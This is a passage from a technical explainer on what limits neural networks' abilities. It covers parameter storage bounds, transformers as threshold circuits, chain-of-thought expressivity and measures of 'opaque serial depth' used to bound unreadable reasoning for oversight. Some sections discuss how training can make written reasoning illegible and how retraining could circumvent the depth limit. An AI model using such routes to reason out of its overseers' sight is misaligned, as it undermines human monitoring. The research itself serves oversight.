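Adler and Shavit apply this to features, the properties of an input that a network detects, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Networks seem to use more features than they have neurons by representing each feature as a pattern across many neurons, which researchers call superposition. If a layer only has to represent features, and few of them are active at once, the number it can represent grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit asked how many features a layer can compute from other features.

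Suppose a layer must rearrange m features into a new order. There are m! possible orders, so the weights need about log₂(m!) bits to specify one, which is roughly m log₂ m. A layer of n neurons with n inputs has n² weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight, m can grow no faster than n²/log n. If n is 4,096 and each weight has 16 bits, the layer's weights hold 268 million bits, which limits m to about 12 million.

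Adler and Shavit prove that a limit of this kind remains even if the network makes some mistakes. They also construct networks that come close to the limit, so the theorem can't be improved much for this type of task. But the theorem assumes that features are either present or absent and that their order matters, and they accept that it may overstate the limit for tasks in which order is irrelevant. The limit doesn't apply to a simple rearrangement, such as reversing the order, because it has a short description, as a multiplication table does. An inspector can use the theorem to bound how many unrelated features a layer can compute, but not how difficult a task the network can do.

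### Facts and skills

Extra computation can improve a network's skill without increasing how much it stores. A looped network runs the same layers several times, so it does more computation without having more parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared networks that ran their layers once with networks that ran them four times, at sizes of 1 million to 40 million parameters. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped networks did better than ordinary ones of the same size on a task that required manipulating knowledge.

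*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found a similar split in larger language models. It compared an ordinary 24-layer model of 1 billion parameters with models that had fewer layers but looped them enough times to match its depth. The looped models were worse at answering factual questions from memory but better on tests of basic reasoning, even though their layers had only a fraction of the parameters.

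The size needed for a given skill has also fallen over time. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues trained six small reference models and fitted curves to predict how their scores would rise with size. They used the curves to calculate how large a reference model would need to be to match a given published model. The published model's capability density is that size divided by its actual size. For example, a model with 3 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2.

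Across 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For instance, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched or beat Mistral-7B, a model almost three times as large released four months earlier. If the trend held for a year, a score that first required 70 billion parameters would require fewer than 6 billion. Xiao and colleagues caution that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models, and a fitted trend may not last. Even so, the trend makes parameter count a poor basis for claiming that a small network lacks a skill.

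### Estimating size from recall

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether factual recall follows the same trend. It gave 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The harder questions ask, for example, when a little-known museum was founded or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and the number of parameters explained 91% of the variation in scores. Among the mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation and active parameters only 41%.

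Newer models did not recall noticeably more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Densing Law predicts 1.29 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month.

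Li explains that the trend is flat because facts cannot be compressed. That cannot be the whole explanation, because networks that store 2 to 4 bits in a 16-bit parameter could in principle store several times more with the same number of parameters. The trend shows that developers have not made storage more efficient in practice, so it is only an empirical limit.

Li also uses the benchmark in reverse, to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models. The 90% prediction range extends about a factor of three in either direction. The problem with failed tests also applies here, because a model that declines to answer looks smaller than it is. The method puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.8 at about 236 billion, a drop that Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

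*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from how well it predicts the next word of famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, that almost every large training set contains. For 19 open dense models, the estimates tracked actual size closely (R² = 0.95). The method also gave correct lower bounds on the size of all 16 mixture-of-experts models tested. It assumes that the developer is not trying to distort the model's predictions on these texts.

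An inspector who has the weights knows the network's size and would want to predict recall from it. Li's results give an expected score for each size, but not a maximum. Nemotron-70B scored as well as the fitted line predicts for a model of about 490 billion parameters. Someone could also deliberately train a small network on the answers, so that it scored far above the line's prediction for its size. If each of the 1,400 answers carried 9 bits, like a founding year, the total would be 12,600 bits, which would fit into about 800 parameters of 16 bits. An inspector could not detect this training from the parameter count.

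## What does the architecture rule out in a single pass?

The number of parameters limits how many facts a network can store. Limits on what it can work out from those facts have to come from the architecture, which fixes the order of the network's operations. The first well-known examples of such limits appeared in *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about the simplest neural networks.

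A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. It cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that it could, with weights w₁ and w₂. Then:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last line.

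The proof covers every choice of weights, so no training can produce a perceptron that computes XOR. But adding a second layer removes the limit. If one perceptron fires when at least one input is 1 and another fires when both are, a third can subtract the second's output from the first's to get XOR.

Minsky and Papert also studied perceptrons with a front layer of detectors, each of which may compute any function of a limited number of inputs. Such a network can tell whether the number of 1s among n inputs is odd only if at least one detector reads all n. To tell whether a drawing is in one piece, the number of inputs per detector must grow with the size of the drawing. Modern results likewise show that some resource must grow with the length of the input.

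### Transformers as threshold circuits

Several layers of perceptrons make up a threshold circuit. Complexity theorists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. They place a problem in the class TC0 if, for every input length n, some threshold circuit solves it, where the depth (the longest path from input to output) is the same for all n and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. These circuits use NOT, AND, OR and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and adding constant inputs can change that threshold to any chosen number.

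*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems that place transformers in this class. The theorems assume that the network has a fixed number of layers and stores each number with about log n bits of precision, where n is the number of tokens.

A number with c·log₂ n bits can take only n^c values, so a circuit can compute any function of two such numbers, such as their product, from a lookup table. A separate AND gate detects each of the n^(2c) possible pairs, and OR gates combine the AND gates' outputs into the bits of the answer. The circuit's depth does not depend on n.

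Adding n numbers is harder, because a table of all the combinations would be far too large. Majority gates can do it by counting. For each number, the circuit puts the bit worth 1 on one wire, the bit worth 2 on two wires, the bit worth 4 on four wires and so on, which takes fewer than n^c wires per number. The total is then the number of wires that carry a 1. For each possible total j, one gate checks whether at least j wires carry a 1. The total is j exactly when gate j fires and gate j + 1 does not, and OR gates write j in binary. Again the depth is the same for every n.

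A transformer layer needs nothing else. For each token i, an attention head computes a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. It gives token j the score s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d, where d is the length of the vectors, and passes on an average of the value vectors in which high scores count for more:

output_i = Σ_j e^(s_ij)·v_j / Σ_j e^(s_ij)

The products, exponentials and divisions are functions of one or two numbers, and the circuit computes the sums by counting. It can process all n² pairs of tokens at the same time, and the rest of the layer processes each token separately. One layer therefore needs only a fixed circuit depth, and L layers need L times that depth. The published proofs include a more careful treatment of rounding than this sketch.

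Real networks use a fixed number of bits for each value, regardless of input length. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, this puts them in an even smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute majority, so no fixed-precision transformer can tell, for inputs of every length, whether most of the bits are 1. But 16 bits are too few only for long inputs, so for shorter ones it is more realistic to assume log n bits, where n is the input length.

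### What lies outside the class

Membership of TC0 limits a transformer only if some problem of interest lies outside the class. The usual candidates come from NC1, which contains TC0 and consists of the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. Two of the hardest problems in NC1 are deciding whether a nested formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is true, and following five cups through a long series of shuffles to give their final order. The argument excludes neither problem if TC0 = NC1, but complexity theorists generally believe the two classes differ. If they do, any transformer of fixed depth and log n precision fails at both problems once the inputs are long enough.

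Neither assumption rules out arithmetic in a single pass. A circuit can add two binary numbers in a fixed depth because it can find every carry at once, even though a carry can travel all the way from right to left. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one, and an OR of ANDs can check this in a fixed depth. Multiplying two n-digit numbers amounts to adding n shifted copies of one of them, which majority gates can also do in a fixed depth. So the theory does not rule out a transformer multiplying two 20-digit numbers without writing out any steps.

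Even for the formula and cup problems, an inspector could not use a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 to work out the input length at which a particular network must fail. TC0 allows circuits of any fixed depth, with a size that can grow as any power of the input length n, while a real model has one depth and reads a limited number of tokens.

The conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 was still open in August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that nobody knew whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. A proof of the conjecture would have answered that question. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a few days in November in which AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and found the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. Aaronson had not expected lower bounds for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Neither result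 decides whether TC0 equals NC1, but they make it hard to predict how long that question will stay open.

Researchers have proved far less than that about threshold circuits. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) shows that circuits with two layers of threshold gates need nearly n³ connections to compute a certain function, or even to do slightly better than guessing. But TC0 circuits can have any fixed number of layers, and their number of connections can grow as any fixed power of n. The function is also artificial and very hard to compute.

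### Limits on composing functions

Another line of work needs no conjecture, because it counts how much information attention can move between tokens. Suppose a prompt lists the teacher of each of n people, then the mother of each of them, and asks for the mother of Anna's teacher. The answer is f(g(Anna)), where g gives a person's teacher and f gives a person's mother. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer cannot always answer such questions if n is large.

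The proof imagines three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows x and has to give the answer. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other, so Faye does not know which entry in her table of f Xavier will need. There are n^n possible tables. If her message has B bits and 2^B is less than n^n, at least two tables must produce the same message. Those two tables differ in some entry, and if Xavier needs that entry, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one.

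In a transformer layer, the last token corresponds to Xavier. Each head passes it a weighted sum of d-dimensional vectors from the tokens that hold f, along with the sum of the weights, which makes d + 1 numbers. With H heads and p bits per number, the total is H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n·log₂ n, the layer must get some questions wrong, whatever its weights are.

With more layers the tokens can exchange messages repeatedly, which makes a proof much harder. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first one for any fixed number of layers. Their task is a chain of L functions, each of which takes the previous result and one extra piece of the question:

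i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_(L−1))

They prove that an L-layer transformer cannot do this for every prompt of n tokens if

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where d is now the number of values in each head. The theorem applies to decoders, the type of transformer behind today's chatbots, in which a token can read only from itself and from earlier tokens. The proof puts the function that the model needs last at the start of the prompt, where its tokens cannot see the question, and gives it the largest table. Chen and colleagues then follow, layer by layer, a large set of tables that the later tokens cannot yet tell apart. After L layers the final token still confuses many versions of f_L, and some of them require different answers.

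With one more layer, L + 1 in total, a narrow decoder can do the task. If tokens can read in both directions, about log L layers are enough. Chen and colleagues also show that proving a similar limit for these two-way transformers would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, so their method is unlikely to extend easily.

Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B is a practical example of these limits. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) reports that it has 26 layers, each with four heads of 256 values, and represents each token with 1,152 values. It reads up to 32,768 tokens. At 16 bits per value, the one-layer formula gives 4 × 1,153 × 16 = 73,792 bits. A table of about 5,900 entries contains more information than that. Two such tables, one listing each person's teacher and the other each person's mother, would fit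 in the prompt, so one layer of this width could not correctly answer "Who is the mother of this person's teacher?" in every case.

For all 26 layers, the theorem applies only if n is at least 2^(14 × 2^104), a number with more than 10^31 digits, because H·d·p is 4 × 256 × 16 = 16,384, or 2^14. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the theorem rules out only a network with one head that carries a single one-bit value. The formula is loose even for one layer, where it requires about 10^67 tokens while the simpler argument needs a few thousand.

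The theorem proves that depth matters, and the limit holds after any further training that doesn't change the architecture. The limit does not apply when the model can reason in writing, because a one-layer transformer can do the same task by writing down each intermediate result. Nobody could use the theorem to show that a real 26-layer model will fail at a question that fits into its prompt.

### Counting serial steps in a real model

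Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantify the serial depth of individual models. They treat a network as a circuit whose gates either apply a function to one number or combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them. The network's serial depth is the number of gates on the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a shallow circuit could replace any network by storing the answer to every possible input in a huge table.

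Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and the network's own code already describes one. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Mark the points where a person could read the content. In an ordinary language model these are the tokens.
2. From each marked point, trace the computation back until every path reaches another marked point.
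3. Count one step for each simple operation. Count log₂ n steps, rounded up, for a sum of n numbers, since a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on.
4. Take the longest path.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the result opaque serial depth because it measures how many consecutive steps a model can take without producing anything readable.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a ReLU. The second takes four steps, one to multiply each unit's four inputs by weights, two to add the results and one to apply the ReLU. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

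The same method works for a language model. In Gemma 3 1B, a layer that looks back over only the last 512 tokens takes 169 steps: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward part, 68 for four normalisations that rescale the values, and 2 for additions. The model has 22 of these layers and four that look back over the whole text, which take 181 steps each at the maximum length. Another 48 steps turn tokens into numbers and back, for a total of 4,490. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for the whole family, and also wrote a program that does it in seconds:

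| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program's figures are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. Both sets of figures are valid upper bounds, but the lower set is more informative. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the 27B model.

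Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts network with 11 billion active parameters and got a depth of 4,096, far below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They take this as a sign that such networks are shallower than ordinary ones of similar size. But their network has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, which explains a good part of the gap.

These figures are proved limits on a concrete model, under the simplifying assumption that every gate counts as one step at a fixed precision. They limit only the number of serial steps, so to conclude that Gemma 3 27B cannot do a task in a single pass, an inspector would have to know that the task needs more than 11,662 steps in a row. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers does not, since a standard hardware multiplier for them is fewer than a hundred logic gates deep. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that shallow circuits cannot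 plan a series of decisions under uncertainty, but it rests on unproven conjectures, so the difficulty with TC0 arises here too.

The program uses only the architecture, so its answer is the same before and after training. By this count, the two small networks from the first section have the same depth, even though one multiplied perfectly and the other failed.

The figure depends on how the network passes information from one pass to the next. An ordinary language model passes on only tokens, so the count restarts at each token, however long the model writes. Some experimental models feed their internal vectors back into the first layer. If people cannot read those vectors, the total depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of passes. If a model keeps an unreadable memory from one conversation to the next, its depth has no fixed limit.

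### A version that ordinary training leaves unchanged

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that decision to the user. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can make its written reasoning harder to follow. A strict judge might then stop counting that reasoning as readable, and the measured depth would jump even though the architecture had not changed.

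*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at the safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a fixed rule. A token counts as a break in the chain if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or deliberately trained the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary prompting, reinforcement learning and training on another model's outputs leave the depth unchanged, even if the text becomes garbled. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training starts, but it doesn't show whether anyone can still understand the text.

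Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have up to 10^26 gates. Since Gemma 3 1B uses 16-bit values, one gate can take in four of them and multiply by fixed weights in the same step. Normalisation can run in parallel with other work. A short-range layer then takes 73 steps instead of 169, and a long-range layer takes 79. With 32 steps at the end, the total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490. Both totals are for the same model and differ only because of the counting rules, so a depth means little unless its source also gives the rules.

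For a standard transformer with L layers, d values per token and a text of S tokens, they give this approximation, with each logarithm rounded up:

depth ≈ L·(4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Gemma 3 1B has a calculated depth of 1,976. Depth grows only logarithmically with width and text length, so it mostly depends on the number of layers. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model needs about 16 times as many active parameters to be twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will grow about 22% a year if computing budgets keep rising at the historical rate. They found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000.

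A known flaw in their count is that it includes steps that could hardly hide any reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, repeatedly normalises small tables of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps. This operation has no learned parameters, but it counts as much as any other long chain under the formal definition.

Someone with the weights could also get around the limit by retraining the network to pass its internal vectors back to the first layer. Repeating this for 1,000 steps would make the network 1,000 times as deep. The limit therefore holds under ordinary fine-tuning but not under further training that changes how the network runs.

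### What models do without written reasoning

Recent tests show that models can do a lot within these limits. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, without a chain of thought. It estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. This is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved so much of the test suite that few tasks were left to distinguish it from a stronger model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics problems.

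The time a person takes on a task does not show how many serial steps a network needs, since a network can do in parallel much of what a person does one thing at a time. But Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several steps in a row, including a multi-hop lookup task that resembles the chain of functions Chen and colleagues studied. This is consistent with their theorem, which at 26 layers or more applies only to prompts of impossible length.

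It is unclear whether Astra improved because it is deeper. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and mention reports that it runs some layers repeatedly. Outsiders cannot check because they do not have the weights or the code.

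Training alone can have such an effect. Bai and colleagues taught a two-layer network to multiply by gradually removing the written steps during training. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this kind of training does not increase depth, so the network that failed after ordinary training evidently had enough depth and lacked only the right weights.

Testing a model without written reasoning, like any test, gives only a lower bound on its ability. Sheffield and colleagues add that there is no standard way to get a model's best performance under this restriction. A model may perform below its ability when it has to answer at once, while heavy fine-tuning for the test may teach it something new. An inspector therefore has a measured ability that may be too low, a depth limit that may be far too high, and no good way to narrow the gap.

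### When a conjecture fails

In October 2026, an important group of conditional limits on how fast attention can be computed lost its support. Attention compares every token with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the number of tokens, and developers have tried many faster substitutes. If no faster method can match attention on every input, then an inspector who finds a faster substitute in a network's code knows that the network falls short of full attention on at least one input.

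*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, September 2026) proves a very strong lower bound on the time needed to approximate attention. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2. Guaranteeing a smaller error on all inputs takes close to n² steps once the vectors and their entries reach a modest size. More exactly, no algorithm can do it in n^(2−q) steps for any fixed q above zero.

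Their proof assumed the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy every clause in a list. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds that even with three variables per clause, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. SETH holds that as the clauses get longer, no algorithm can keep a fixed advantage over trying every combination.

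*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) details a standard construction that links SAT to comparing pairs of vectors. The construction splits the variables into two halves and lists the 2^(n/2) possible settings of each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per clause, 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy every clause exactly when their vectors never have a 1 in the same place. An algorithm that could find such a pair among q vectors in q^1.9 steps, instead of about q², could be used to solve SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which would contradict SETH.

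More elaborate constructions of this kind show that finding the closest pair of vectors between two sets is also hard. Attention gives more weight to vectors that are similar, so a fast way to approximate attention would find close pairs quickly, and would therefore solve SAT faster than is possible under SETH. According to Haverbeck and colleagues, essentially all earlier lower bounds for attention also relied on SETH.

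OpenAI then published an algorithm that solves SAT, for any fixed clause length, in about 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)) steps. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which refutes ETH and therefore SETH. The theorems about attention are still correct, but they assume SETH, so they no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions.

In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that the conclusions may still be true. A fast algorithm for attention would give a fast one for SAT, but not the reverse. The new SAT algorithm is also not necessarily fast in practice. With n = one million variables, the exponent is still about 97% of n if the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are binary. Fortnow adds that the algorithm brings nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest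 tour of a set of cities.

Researchers have begun to look for other assumptions that would imply these limits. Zhou recovers the near-n² limits for several ways of comparing sequences from a new, unproven hypothesis about a special family of SAT problems whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows. These comparisons include edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn one string into another. Zhou's result does not yet restore the limits on attention, because Haverbeck and colleagues' theorem concerns vectors whose length is proportional to log n, and Zhou's construction produces longer ones.

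## What limit remains when the model can write out its reasoning and use tools?

The limits in the previous section apply to a single pass, but a language model usually makes many passes to write an answer. It produces one token, adds it to the text and runs all its layers again on the longer text. Each pass can start from what the previous one wrote, so the longest possible chain of operations grows with the text. Google DeepMind counts 4,490 serial steps in one pass of Gemma 3 1B, so writing 1,000 tokens allows a chain of about 4.5 million steps.

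The five cups from the previous section show why this helps. A model of fixed depth probably cannot follow an arbitrarily long series of shuffles in one pass. If it writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle, each pass only has to apply the next shuffle to the last written order. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible shuffles, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every case, however long the series is.

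Extra tokens add depth to a transformer's computation only if they carry intermediate results. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that receive a long row of meaningless filler symbols after the input. The filler lets the network do more calculation in parallel, but with a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of precision, the network still solves exactly the problems in TC0. Inside the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. An ordinary language model can return results to the bottom layer only by writing them as tokens, and filler symbols contain no results.

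### What each amount of writing makes possible

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it may write for an input of length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta list their results together with later ones:

| Tokens written | What transformers can compute | Attention assumed | Precision assumed |
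|---|---|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside TC0 | Softmax | About log n bits |
| About n | Nothing that needs much more than n² time | Averaging hard | About log n bits |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Averaging hard | About log n bits |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can | Softmax | About log n bits |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can | Averaging hard | Unlimited |

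Real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. Averaging hard attention is an idealisation in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring tokens and weights them equally. With about n tokens, a transformer with this idealised attention can already solve the cup problem and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n. Because transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens match P, they provably cannot solve any problem outside it. Perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board is provably outside P, so no such transformer can play perfectly on boards of every size. This result does not limit play on the ordinary 8-by-8 board.

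The positive half of the proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes and where it moves. The transformer writes one token per step, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and its move. It has no tape, so it finds the symbol under the head in three steps:

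1. Add up all past moves to get the head's position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was there.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. Its moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so it is now at cell 1. It last wrote B there, so it reads B.

Attention computes averages rather than sums, which makes positions harder to compare. At token i it gives x/i instead of the position x, so the value for the same cell changes from token to token. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by forming the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scaling it to length 1, which cancels i. Two such vectors have an inner product of 1 exactly when their positions are equal. The network must be able to rescale a chosen part of its internal vector, which is slightly more than standard transformers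 allow. The construction also stops each token from attending to itself.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a softmax transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens, even with fixed precision like that of real networks. The result holds when T is at most a fixed power of the input length n and the number of entries in the transformer's vectors grows in proportion to log n.

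### Does more writing always help?

In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that letting transformers write more tokens allows them to solve some additional problems. Let CoT(r) be the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing about r(n) tokens on inputs of length n. If r(n) is at least n and grows reasonably smoothly, then for any ε above zero, CoT(r^(1+ε)) contains problems that CoT(r) does not. For example, some problem can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens but not with about n.

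The proof uses two known simulations. A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing about t tokens, and a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens in at most about t³ steps. By a classical theorem, Turing machines can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³, so a transformer can solve more problems by writing about t⁹ tokens than by writing t.

Le and colleagues narrow the gap by contradiction. They suppose that going from r to r^(1+ε) tokens would gain nothing. Adding filler to the input increases its length n, so the same number of written tokens is a smaller power of n. They use this to show that going to r^(1+2ε) would gain nothing either. Repeating the argument extends this to 4ε, 8ε and so on. With ε = 0.01, ten rounds reach r^11.24, which contradicts the gap between t and t⁹.

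The theorem assumes averaging hard attention and about log n bits of precision. It doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, so the limit is proved for every transformer that meets those assumptions, whatever its weights. But it doesn't identify a practical task that needs the extra tokens, and the case of fewer than n tokens remains open.

In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) give a lower bound on the number of tokens a model must write for specific tasks, including telling whether a string of n bits has more ones than zeros and whether a path connects two points in a network. They assume that wherever the text is split in two, each pass can carry only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of tokens from the earlier part to the later part. Under this assumption, the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input.

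The limit depends on this assumption, because a transformer with log n bits of precision could count the ones in a single pass by averaging the bits. Still, Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in line with the length of the input, and that its performance dropped substantially when they gave it too few tokens. These results support their picture of how current models work, but they are only empirical evidence of a limit.

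### What some weights can do and what these weights can do

Most of these theorems are about whether there is a transformer that can solve a given problem. CoT(n²), for instance, contains every problem for which suitable weights exist, and different problems may need different weights. The negative results therefore apply to every weights file with the right architecture, but the positive results don't show that any particular file makes good use of its extra passes.

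Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three trained models on five benchmarks, with and without written reasoning. Without it, they had to answer within 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. With it, they could write up to 2,048. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and then with written reasoning:

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
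|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written reasoning raised the mathematics scores by 54 to 68 percentage points but barely changed the scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. It made the smallest model much worse on HumanEval, so a given set of weights will not necessarily benefit from writing more.

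Kurtulush attributes the pattern to serial depth, labelling the mathematics benchmarks as deep and the question-answering ones as shallow. The scores are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear. The labels were rough, and when a language model checked the finer categories behind them, agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.29, against a target of 0.7). Kurtulush also acknowledges that the models may have seen the shallow benchmarks in training. A GSM8K problem takes only two to eight steps, so no theorem rules out solving it in one pass through 28 or more layers. The results show what these models learned to do without writing out their reasoning, which may be far less than their architecture allows.

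### Running any program from a prompt

Two experiments do establish what particular trained weights can compute. They use a Lag system, a very simple computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, finds the matching rule, adds the one or two symbols the rule gives to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. With the rule AB → C, the string ABCA becomes BCAC. Some Lag systems are universal, which means they can run any program encoded in the starting string.

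Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found a single prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a universal Lag system. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same for a Llama 4 model with a system of 1,857 rules. They removed randomness from the model's choices, so the same input always gives the same output. The model's input at each step is only the fixed prompt and two symbols, so 1,857 checks cover every situation that can arise.

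Earlier work had reached universality by connecting a transformer to an external memory. Here the memory is the string itself, which can grow far beyond what the model reads at once. A simple outside procedure has to store the string and give the model the next two symbols. The model itself looks up a rule in a table. The reading position must travel through the whole string before returning to the same place, so a program would run extremely slowly.

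Lewandowski and colleagues then showed that networks with random weights are universal too. They trained only a code that translated the symbols into the network's inputs and its outputs back into symbols. This worked for transformers and for other architectures above a certain minimum size. Universality therefore isn't evidence that training produced any skill. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a network easier to program by letting people give it instructions in ordinary language.

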